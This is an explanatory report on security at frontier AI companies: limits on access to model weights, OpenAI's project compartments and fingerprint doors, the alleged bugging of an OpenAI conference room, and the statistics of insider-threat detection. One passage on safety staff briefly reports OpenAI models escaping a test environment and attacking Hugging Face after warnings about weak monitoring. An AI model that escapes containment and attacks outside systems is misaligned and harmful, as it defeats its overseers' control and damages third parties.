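Strict limits hinder research because many researchers need to look inside a model. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives full access to the weights, which would break its SL3 rules. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access would have to wait at least 24 hours so that several people could object. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so many outside components.

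RAND's experts disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to model weights to the low tens. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure otherwise, while others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They were just as divided over egress limits, which some thought extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, and others thought ineffective and very damaging.

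Better tools can reduce the conflict. To adjust a model, for example, a researcher could send it inputs, receive the results from its final layer, and send back the corrections that training requires, all without seeing the weights. But these tools need careful design. If a function returned one weight at a time, an engineer could run it repeatedly until they had the whole model.

Anthropic has been testing how much productivity it would lose under the strictest version. In early 2026 it planned to build a small imitation of its research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that by May the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years and had postponed the first phase to September. By October it had built prototypes and run work in them to measure the lost productivity, but its update gives no figure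 for the loss. It had done little on physical security.

In the same update, Anthropic said it planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments in the near future. This seems a sensible place to start, because answering customers only requires text to go in and out, so strict limits should disrupt work least there. Strict limits are harder to justify for research copies, where a day's delay can hold up an experiment. But a company worried about losing ground to competitors should also consider what a competitor would gain from stolen weights.

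### Whether narrow access means less surveillance

If few people can reach the weights, the company has less reason to watch everyone else closely. At a company with 5,000 employees, RAND's highest cap of 100 people would be 2 per cent of the staff. In line with this reasoning, RAND's SL4 measures put everyone who can use the company's internal systems under a general insider-risk programme, and people with direct access to the weights under a stricter one that includes some monitoring of the individuals themselves.

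The access request described above also requires fairly little personal information. The company has to know which account requested the weights, why, who approved the request and what the account did afterwards. It doesn't need to record every employee's keystrokes or estimate who is unhappy.

Some general monitoring would remain necessary. An outsider can take over any employee's laptop and use it to work towards the weights, so security software has to run on every laptop. A cap on copying also does not stop someone from sabotaging a model during training. The risk of sabotage is one reason Anthropic gives for what it calls an "eyes on everything" approach. By 1 January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by people and by AI systems. That would cover many employees who never touch the weights. Anthropic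 is therefore extending surveillance while it narrows access, so narrower access at other companies may not spare their staff from surveillance.

Protecting research ideas is another reason to monitor more people, because so many staff need to know them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, and lists 44 ways to steal them. An egress limit can't stop someone from taking an idea they can remember, so a company that wants to protect an idea has to restrict who learns it, as OpenAI does with its closed projects.

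## OpenAI's closed projects and fingerprint doors

In 2024 OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, under the codename Strawberry. Only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. The Financial Times described this practice, called "information tenting", in July 2025. It also reported fingerprint readers at some doors, computers that never connect to the internet, and a rule blocking unapproved internet connections. The newspaper's findings, which McKay summarises in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, came largely from people close to the company.

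### Compartments and blocked connections

A compartment is a project whose information is open only to named people. Usually someone keeps a list of members, and only people on it can open the project's documents, code and chat channels. OpenAI's compartments also covered conversations between teams, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Only the limits on conversation protect an idea simple enough to explain aloud, but they depend on staff remembering who is allowed to hear what, since software can't stop colleagues from talking in person.

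Compartments can also make a leak easier to investigate. If a research idea known to 40 people turns up at a rival, the company can start with those 40 and leave everyone else's records alone.

Some staff found the early version almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. For example, an outside engineer asked to speed up one piece of a project's training code needs to see that piece, but not the test results or the launch date. With a single list of members, the company has to show the engineer the whole project or none of it. McKay reports that OpenAI later refined the approach, but the details are not public.

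Narrower permissions would help, and OpenAI already had a tool for granting them. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service called AccessManager. When staff search for a resource they need, an AI model suggests a specific role that grants access to it, so that they don't request a broad one. People check the suggestion, and access to sensitive resources expires unless someone renews it.

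The same post shows that the internet rule was at least a year old when the newspaper reported it. By June 2024 OpenAI's research systems could connect only to destinations on an approved list. The protection this gives depends on which destinations are approved, and OpenAI said that some research needed exceptions and that other controls made up for them. Keeping a computer offline avoids the risk of approving an unsafe destination, but someone then has to carry every file to and from it, which slows down the research.

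### Copying a model without entering the building

OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models by distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers to a large number of questions, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*. DeepSeek had not responded to the accusation when the security measures became public. OpenAI denied that any one incident had prompted them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* said the company was investing heavily in security and privacy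 "as we seek to lead the industry".

Unlike theft by staff, distillation requires only a customer account, so fingerprint readers and compartments do nothing to stop it. A company has to look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, and limit or close them. Distillation also produces only an imitation of a model already available to customers, while a thief on the staff could take an unreleased model or the research methods behind the next one.

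DeepSeek's alleged copying is therefore an odd reason to put fingerprint readers on doors. DeepSeek's success may still have made OpenAI more worried about theft in general, because it showed how quickly a rival could catch up.

### Most of the code in one repository

Sixteen months after the Financial Times described these closed projects, Reuters reported on the shared repository that let anyone with code access see details of many other projects. The five people behind the report, which AsiaOne republished, said OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code storage service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. If they are right, employees who were not allowed to hear about a project might still have been able to read its code.

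OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. This could also be true, since "much" is not all and some of the complaints date from before ChatGPT. The company also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five confirmed this. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that the report does not show that the shared repository led to any leak.

Keeping code in one repository makes it easier to change several projects at once, but harder to apply least privilege. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that on GitHub, permission to read code applies to a whole repository. A company can require a folder's owners to approve changes to it, but cannot hide the folder from people who can read the rest. If two groups should not see each other's code, the company must keep their code in separate repositories.

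The size of the shared repository once gave it some protection, because an engineer looking for a particular training method would have had to work out which folders mattered, what the abbreviations meant and how thousands of files fitted together. AI agents are built to do this by searching code, following the links between its parts and explaining what they find.

A person who reads 500 lines of code an hour would need 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, to read a repository of 10 million lines. A hundred agents reading 100,000 lines an hour each would finish in one hour. A thief would search for the interesting parts instead of reading everything, but agents speed up that search too. They also make the theft harder to notice, because heavy reading no longer stands out in behaviour analytics software when many engineers use agents that read large amounts of code every day.

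Broad staff access also helps outsiders. In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, took over an OpenAI employee's account and reached the shared repository in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change to prove they had access, and stopped without reading the code. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers first reported the problem. Other outside researchers found flaws that could have exposed internal code and staff messages, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened New York Times report. Those researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their warnings.

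In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. The report doesn't give the number of engineers. Radar Digital reports that in November OpenAI announced a new round of security tests with an outside company.

The company also uses AI to find weaknesses that an attacker's AI might find. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman warns that AI makes forgotten permissions easier to exploit, and says the company's own models now search for accounts with too much access. The models also make the first assessment of almost all its security alerts. This use of AI should help with permissions left open by accident, but it does less about a shared repository that the company deliberately opened to its engineers.

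### How a fingerprint door works

Fingerprint verification begins with enrolment. A security officer checks the new employee's identity, and the employee presses a finger on a sensor several times. Software records the positions and directions of the points where the skin's ridges end or fork, and this list becomes the template. The template is only as reliable as the officer's check, because a recruit who enrols under a false name will match that name at every later scan.

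At the door, the system uses the employee's badge to find their template. The software makes a new list of points from the finger on the sensor, lines it up with the template and calculates a match score. If the template has 40 points and the software finds 30 of them in the right places, a simple score would be 75 out of 100. Even the correct finger rarely scores 100, because it lands at a slightly different angle each time and may be dry, wet or cut.

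The door opens if the score reaches a threshold, which the company can adjust. Lowering the threshold lets in more strangers (false acceptances), and raising it turns away more employees (false rejections). The table uses invented error rates for a company where 2,000 employees each pass through five fingerprint doors a day, for a total of 10,000 scans.

| Threshold | Chance of accepting a stranger's finger | Chance of rejecting the right finger | Employees' scans wrongly rejected per day |
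|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| 60 | 1 in 100,000 | 6% | 600 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 would make a stranger with a borrowed badge ten times less likely to get in, but it would cause another 400 false rejections a day. That looks like a bad trade, because at 50 the stranger already has almost no chance of fooling the fingerprint reader and would do better to follow an employee through the door. Employees who keep getting rejected are also more likely to hold doors open for one another. OpenAI also has turnstiles, which make it harder to follow someone in because they let through one person at a time.

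A second try solves most false rejections, but people with worn or faint fingerprints tend to fail repeatedly. More of the 200 employees rejected at a threshold of 50 would therefore fail twice than the 4 expected if each try were independent. The company needs another way to let them in, such as a guard who compares their face with a photograph, and an impostor may try that route instead.

These measures don't stop an employee who is allowed through the door. The next section covers the case of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in one of the company's conference rooms.

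### Where to keep the template

A company can store each fingerprint template on the employee's card or keep all of them in a central database. With a card, the reader compares the finger with the template on the chip, and the company need not keep a copy. Someone who steals a card gets only one person's template. The card needs a digital signature from the company, or an impostor could put their own template on a blank card and pass the check. An employee who loses the card has to enrol again.

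With a central database, staff can enrol once and use any door, even without a card if the system searches all the templates for a match. But a single breach could expose everyone's templates. The company could also use the database for new purposes, such as checking whose fingerprint is on a document. For a company that only wants to control its doors, the card seems better. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly which it uses. Some laws on biometric data also affect the choice, as a later section explains.

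A stolen fingerprint template is harder to replace than a stolen password because an employee's fingerprints don't change. Although a template is not a picture, researchers have used templates to rebuild fingerprint images good enough to fool some matching software. A company can reduce the damage by scrambling each template with a secret key. After a theft, it can issue new keys and enrol everyone again, provided the thief did not also get the original fingerprints. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which held records on people with security clearances, said hackers had stolen the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people.

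### Closed rooms and closed buildings

OpenAI's offices have "tented spaces" for closed projects, and private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. Meta's Superintelligence Lab, by contrast, has its own closed building.

Meta's arrangement is simpler to run because there are fewer doors to guard, and probably easier to work in because people inside can talk freely. But if the building has no further divisions, one dishonest member of the lab could overhear everything. OpenAI's smaller areas limit what each person hears but require more doors and more rules to remember. Meta's approval rule for senior vice-presidents applies least privilege to people who are often exempt from it. A closed building does not protect files that people elsewhere can open over the network.

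### Who gets to see the work

Secrecy can slow research even when it works as intended. Two teams may spend weeks on the same fault because neither is allowed to tell the other, and an engineer who has already fixed it may never hear that the teams need help. These losses are hard to measure because there is no record of the conversations that secrecy prevented.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that stronger protection for the company's research systems had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, though those measures were mainly meant to contain AI models, not staff. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, argued that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. If he is right, a company will tend to loosen any rule that its researchers think slows them down too much,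 as OpenAI did with its early compartments.

Compartments are a particular problem for safety staff, who cannot judge work they are not allowed to see. Months before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two employees warned executives by email that the newest models were not being monitored properly during testing. They could give this warning only because they had access to the work. According to Business Standard, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and added no new protections. Brockman has since acknowledged that OpenAI underestimated its models' hacking abilities.

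One solution is to put safety reviewers inside each project. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Reviewers inside a project see its work every day, but may find it hard to object if their manager wants to release the model.

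A central team is more independent than reviewers inside each project, but it needs access to every closed project. At a company with 20 closed projects, a central team of ten would mean ten people who know about all 20, each a valuable recruit for a foreign intelligence service, while two reviewers inside each project would mean 40 people who each know about one. The central team seems worth the risk if it is small and the company logs what its members open, because only they can notice a danger that arises from two projects together. They also need the right to enter any project without its manager's permission, or the manager could keep them out of the projects that most need review.

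Compartments also make it harder to report a danger anonymously. If only 40 people know about a project, the company has only 40 people to investigate when someone talks to a regulator or a journalist, just as it would after a theft.

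## The recording device found at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, and prosecutors accuse him of hiding it there. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial. Most of the defences described so far protect files, so they don't stop a hidden microphone from recording speech.

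### What prosecutors allege

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the conference room or join meetings there. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners.

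Prosecutors say he first gathered information from an internal AI tool that answers employees' questions. Between 17 August and 16 September, he allegedly asked it about building addresses, room sizes, calendars and where executives met outside partners, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). One question was "can you list today's meeting in this room".

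From 24 to 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to get help building a recorder. The prompts covered live listening, speech-triggered recording, and encrypting the memory card. Some mentioned technical details of the device that OpenAI later found, including its hardware address. The FBI connects the account to Alfozan because it referred to his own chatbot account and shared identifiers with it. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

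The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. OpenAI called it "sophisticated", although the board is an ordinary commercial product. The company thinks someone installed it around 28 September. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days that month, and for more than four hours on the 28th, according to Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026).

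The room had no camera of its own when the recorder was installed, but it had one by 5 October, when Alfozan allegedly came in and looked behind the television. He left a bag in a printer room the same day. Security staff opened it, found his wallet, his identity card and a second board of the same make, and removed the board. Alfozan collected the bag the next day and then reported a credit card, about $500 and several other items stolen, but did not list the board. Some later reports, including KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), describe the 5 October footage as showing him planting the device. That cannot be the device in the complaint, which staff had found five days earlier.

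Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. That the charge covers attempts could matter at trial, because nobody could recover or decrypt any file on the memory card.

### The defence and the fight over bail

One of Alfozan's lawyers, William Pernik, told the BBC that the allegations "appear wholly out of character for him" and asked the public to withhold judgment. Since then the two sides have mostly argued in public about whether he should be in jail before the trial. The trial will start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

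On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail because he saw a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors said Alfozan, his wife and their son had one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), prosecutors also cited his messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who was allegedly recruiting him to work on an AI project there. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay bail of any amount, which the judge compared to "a blank check".

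Five weeks later the same judge released Alfozan on bail. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He was to pay half of the $1 million bond himself, and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

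The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). They said many of the discussions might involve trade secrets. They also alleged that he had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content, and that representatives of a foreign government took part in at least one recorded meeting, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

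Both sides could be right, since a person can secretly record meetings without passing the recordings to anyone. But if someone installed the recorder on 28 September, it cannot have made recordings throughout the month, so there must have been an earlier installation or another device.

On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer said he was complying with all the conditions of his release.

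### How investigators got the evidence

The table separates records that OpenAI was already keeping from those that someone sought after the device was found. The public accounts do not always show which kind a record is, so a few entries are inferences.

| Evidence | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| First recorder | OpenAI staff found it, but the company has not said whether they were making a routine check |
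| Office camera footage from September | Routine monitoring, probably reviewed after the find |
| Questions to the internal AI tool | Routine records, probably searched after the find |
| Contents of the first recorder | Targeted examination by OpenAI after the find |
| Conference-room footage from 5 October | Targeted surveillance, with a camera that OpenAI added after the find |
| Second recorder | OpenAI's search of Alfozan's bag after the find |
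| Prompts on his wife's chatbot account | Unclear, because prosecutors have not named the chatbot |
| Audio files and transcripts on his computer | Law enforcement |
| Messages with Saudi contacts | Law enforcement |

As in Linwei Ding's case at Google, routine records seem to have been more useful for reconstructing events than for alerting anyone to them. OpenAI had a month of footage and a list of questions about executive meetings, but there is no public evidence that either led anyone to the recorder.

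### What OpenAI's models contributed

OpenAI said it used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and in this way identified the employee who had planted it. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that the company then referred the matter to the FBI. OpenAI also said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

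The statement could describe several very different tasks. A model might have identified the circuit board from a photograph, worked out what its software did, or searched employees' questions to the internal tool for signs of interest in that room. OpenAI has not said which of these its models did, whether they also flagged innocent people, or who checked the answer. Without those details, the case is weak evidence that AI can find a spy among thousands of employees.

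OpenAI has also not explained how Alfozan got into a room he was not authorized to enter. Gioino asked whether the company had received any alert about his questions before the device was found, but OpenAI had not replied when her article appeared.

The chatbot account raises a more serious privacy question. If the chatbot belonged to another company, the FBI probably obtained the prompts through a legal order. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI held the prompts and may have been able to search them without asking anyone outside the company. Alfozan's wife did not work at OpenAI and had not agreed to any workplace monitoring. An AI company that investigates its staff should say whether it ever searches their families' accounts, and under what rules.

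### Would behaviour analytics have caught him?

Behaviour analytics software would have had little suspicious activity to detect. It is normal for new employees to ask about meeting rooms, and for someone whose desk is nearby to pass the same door every day. The prompts about building a recorder were on a private account. The recorder saved sound to its own memory card, so the recordings would not appear in a log of company files.

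A more basic difficulty is that spies are rare. If a company has 5,000 staff, 2 of them spies, and uses a test that catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, the test will flag on average 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 spies and 4,998 × 0.01, or about 50, innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is therefore 1.8 / (1.8 + 50), or about 3.5 per cent. A manager who hears that the test is "99 per cent accurate" on innocent staff may easily assume that a flagged person is almost certainly a spy.

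Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent reduces the false alarms to about 5 and raises the chance that a flagged person is guilty to 26 per cent, but roughly three out of four flagged people would still be innocent.

Companies also run these tests continuously, so every employee has many chances to be flagged by mistake. If a weekly test has a 1 per cent false alarm rate and its errors are independent, an innocent person's chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41 per cent.

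| Testing | Wrongly flags | Innocent people flagged | Spies flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1% | 50 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| Once | 0.1% | 5 | 1.8 | 26% |
| Weekly for a year | 1% | 2,034 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Weekly for a year | 0.1% | 253 | 2 | 0.8% |

The company could wait for two alerts in a row before acting. If errors were independent from week to week, any two consecutive weeks would produce only 0.5 false cases and 1.6 true ones on average. But an engineer who works nights for good reasons will look unusual every week, so a second alert may add no information. Waiting would also miss a spy who acts only once.

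The software can still be useful despite these figures. An analyst could look at 50 alerts in a week and close most of them after checking a calendar or a work ticket. But the company cannot reasonably question 50 people or search their messages based on the alerts alone.

Once staff find a recorder, an employee flagged by monitoring is much more likely to be responsible, because the company then knows that somebody put it there. Suppose that 2 per cent of employees were often near the room and 1 per cent had asked the internal tool about executive meetings. If the two facts are unrelated, only about one innocent person in 5,000 would fit both. In practice they are related, since executive assistants would fit both by doing their jobs. The overlap gives investigators a short list of people to check, but they still need evidence linking one of them to the device.

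Some physical measures would have helped without monitoring employees. OpenAI could inspect executive rooms regularly, lock them between meetings and disable spare USB ports. If the recorder offered live listening, a scan for unknown wireless devices might also have found it. In DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026), researchers call for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. For the internal tool, that could mean hiding an executive's meetings from employees who aren't involved in them. AI agents create a similar problem with OpenAI's shared code repository.

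### Research on detecting insiders with AI

Researchers have reported detectors about as good as the one in the example. *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* (Duc Le and colleagues, 2020) describes one that caught up to 85 per cent of malicious insiders with a false-positive rate of 0.78 per cent. If those rates applied to people, the company of 5,000 would get 39 false alarms and 1.7 true ones.

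Their data came from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, whose simulated office logs are the standard test in this field. One popular version covers 1,000 employees over about 17 months. In one scenario, a person who has never worked late starts logging in at night, copies data to a USB drive and uploads it to WikiLeaks. In another, someone browses job sites and then takes files to a competitor. The logs cover logins, USB drives, files, email and web browsing, but not office cameras or questions to an AI assistant, so a detector trained on them would have had almost no data on the conduct prosecutors allege at OpenAI.

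Malicious staff are also far too common in this version, at 70 out of 1,000, which can make a detector look better than it is. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines the share of culprits caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Counted by person, the test that catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of others would score about 0.89 on the simulated company, but 0.07 if there were 2 spies among 5,000 staff.

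Newer work uses large language models. *Audit-LLM* (2024), by Chengyu Song and colleagues, divides the job of reading logs among several AI agents. One agent breaks the task into smaller checks, another builds tools for them, and a third uses the tools to reach a verdict. Because a model may reach a conclusion that the logs don't support, a second copy of the third agent debates the verdict with it. This should make the reasoning easier for an analyst to follow. However, the team tested the system on public datasets, including CERT's, so the results don't show how many false alarms a company should expect from its own staff.

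*Chimera* (2025), by Jiongchi Yu and colleagues, used AI agents to simulate the employees of three organisations, one of them a technology company. The agents held meetings, wrote to each other and planned their days, while some carried out attacks of 15 kinds. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on the resulting logs, compared with 0.99 on CERT's data. The drop suggests that the detectors had partly learned the quirks of CERT's simulation, and they might do even worse in a real office.

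Data from real people is scarce. For the *TWOS* dataset (2017), Athul Harilal and colleagues recorded 24 students during a week-long competition that gave them reasons to cheat, but students in a game are a poor substitute for engineers with careers at stake. Companies have better records but rarely share them, and undetected spies appear even in those records as ordinary employees.

### How to run a fair investigation

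A company should open a case against a named person only when it has a specific fact to explain, such as a hidden recorder or a confidential file sent to a private account. An unusual behaviour score should lead only to a quick check of work records, ideally with the name hidden. Two people, including one from outside the security team, should approve any move from that check to a full case. The second opinion is particularly useful if the suspect has recently criticised the company. This situation comes up again in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

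Searches should be limited to what the discovery justifies. After finding a recorder in one room, investigators have good reason to review footage from nearby cameras and questions asked about that room in the weeks before, but not to read everything the suspect wrote all year. The camera that OpenAI added seems proportionate, since it covered one room after a serious find. The bag search is harder to judge without knowing whether staff opened the bag to find its owner or because they already suspected him. Searches of private accounts and home computers should be left to the police, who can ask a judge for a warrant.

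Investigators also have to preserve evidence before the suspect hears about the case. Google's delay after it questioned Ding shows the risk. Investigators should copy the relevant logs before they are automatically deleted, work on a copy of any device, and record who handled the original. They should also keep evidence that points away from the suspect. Two people should list a bag's contents and sign the list. Without one, an employer cannot easily prove what its staff did or did not take, as Alfozan's complaint about missing cash and headphones shows.

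Once the evidence is secure, the suspect should get a hearing before any decision to dismiss. They should be able to see the main evidence, bring a lawyer or colleague, and respond to someone who did not run the investigation. If an AI model flagged them, they should also see the underlying records, because a score alone gives them nothing specific to respond to. The company can suspend their access in the meantime, preferably while keeping them on full pay. A suspect who faces criminal charges may have good reason to refuse to talk, and the company should not treat silence as a confession. OpenAI's public statement said only that "the employee has been terminated", so it is not clear whether Alfozan had a chance to respond first.

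Nationality should play no part in the decision to open a case. When the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, the Director of National Intelligence spoke of "foreign threats", but the charge concerns a recording device and does not require a link to a foreign government. Alfozan's nationality is not evidence that he planted a device. His alleged contacts and travel plans are specific to him, and they bear on whether he would return for trial.

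Suspecting staff because of their nationality would also work badly. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 employees come from a country whose citizens are ten times as likely as other staff to be spies, a deliberately extreme assumption. If 2 spies are expected in total, about 0.6 would be among the 200 and 1.4 among everyone else. A company that watched only the 200 would miss most of the spying, and each person it watched would have a 99.7 per cent chance of being innocent. Those employees would also have a good reason not to report an approach by a foreign official, for fear of becoming suspects themselves.

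A simple safeguard is to remove the person's name, nationality and birthplace from a request to open a case before someone reviews it. The company should open a case only if the conduct alone justifies one. It should also record how many alerts and cases involve each nationality, including those that uncover no wrongdoing, because software trained on past investigations can repeat their bias even without data on nationality. Foreign travel, calls at odd hours and messages in another language can all act as proxies for nationality, and they are common among people with family abroad.

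## Screening recruits and staff for foreign pressure

Screening is meant to find foreign agents, and employees under pressure from a foreign state, before anything is stolen. OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from US intelligence and law enforcement to help with this. US law lets companies look into much of a recruit's past, but it sharply limits lie-detector tests and selection by nationality. Governments can check far more than companies can, but they still miss people who later betray them.

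### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA, according to the Financial Times article that Constantin summarises. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff.

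虎嗅网 describes two of Anthropic's job adverts. One is for a threat-intelligence engineer, paid $320,000 to $405,000, who tracks hostile hacking groups outside the company. The other is for an internal-risk investigator, who follows up alerts about staff, looks for signs that an outsider is targeting an employee, and conducts "sensitive interviews". OpenAI has raised its requirements for insider-risk investigators, from three years' experience in early 2024 to eight now for the senior post.

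The Revelio Labs figures mentioned earlier, which rise to 33 for Anthropic and 22 for OpenAI in 2026, reached the press through a Reuters article of 12 November. It is unclear whether they count hires or job adverts. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, treats them as hires, while 虎嗅网 uses a word for recruitment that could also mean adverts. Anthropic's figures total 56 over three years, including 9 in 2024. If these are adverts, the company may have filled far fewer posts, particularly since a former Secret Service agent quoted by Ma said that "demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience".

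AI companies may be hiring former intelligence officers to win government contracts as well as to counter spies. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush to hire them to contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which the companies want as their share prices come under threat. A former official who knows how those agencies buy things is useful to a sales team.

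### Impostor applicants

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that it had received applicants with false identities and that it expects more of them. The company did not say in the filing how many had tried or whether any had succeeded.

Ordinary hiring checks can miss a good impostor. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise cyberattacks, hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. The engineer was a North Korean using a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 found out because the engineer's new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. Many North Korean operatives mainly want the salary, which helps fund their government, but the magazine Security Management has also described corporate espionage as a goal.

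Schemes to get North Korean workers hired remotely depend on nobody meeting the new employee in person. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran a laptop farm, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies.

The best defence against impostors is therefore to meet the recruit in person. The company can check the recruit's face against a passport, confirm that the same person did the interviews, and hand over the laptop at the same meeting. It can also call former employers on numbers it has looked up itself, because an impostor may supply a friend's number. These checks are not expensive for a company that pays engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year. However, they don't help with a recruit who applies under their real name but is vulnerable to foreign pressure, for example because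 their brother is in a foreign prison.

### What an employer can check

The table shows what a private company could reasonably do, with the strictest checks for people who can reach model weights.

| Subject | Before hiring | During employment |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Compare the applicant with an official document, preferably in person | Repeat the check before giving access to more sensitive systems |
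| Work history | Confirm jobs, degrees and publications with their source | Look again when someone changes role |
| Finances | Order a credit report where the law allows it | Ask about serious debts or unexplained income |
| Outside interests | Ask about other jobs, investments and foreign funding; search company registers | Require a yearly declaration and repeat the search |
| Travel | Ask little, since past trips mostly show where a person's family lives | Ask for notice of trips, lend a clean laptop and suspend access to weights |

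Outside interests probably deserve the most attention, partly because it is easier to search a company register than to judge someone's loyalties. Linwei Ding, for example, founded a company in Shanghai while he still worked at Google.

An employee may not know who is behind an outside offer. FedAgent's *Worries Grow that Laid Off Feds are Prime Targets to Become Spies* describes a network of fake consulting and headhunting firms that approached former US officials and AI researchers. An analyst connected the firms through overlapping websites and a shared internet address. A researcher who answers an advert from one of these firms may believe the work is ordinary paid consulting. A company that asks staff to report unusual offers, and does not hold the reports against them, could learn of an approach at this stage.

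US law regulates how companies gather this information. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a report from a background-check company must first tell the person and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy so they can point out mistakes. California generally bars employers from using credit reports, but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover many AI researchers. California employers cannot normally demand the password to a personal social media account, although they can read public posts.

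Some security professionals want to go much further. Michael Evanoff, security chief of the camera company Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state, suggests that companies important to national security examine recruits' finances, social lives and social media, and use lie detectors if necessary. They would also check employees' finances regularly after hiring them, according to 虎嗅网.

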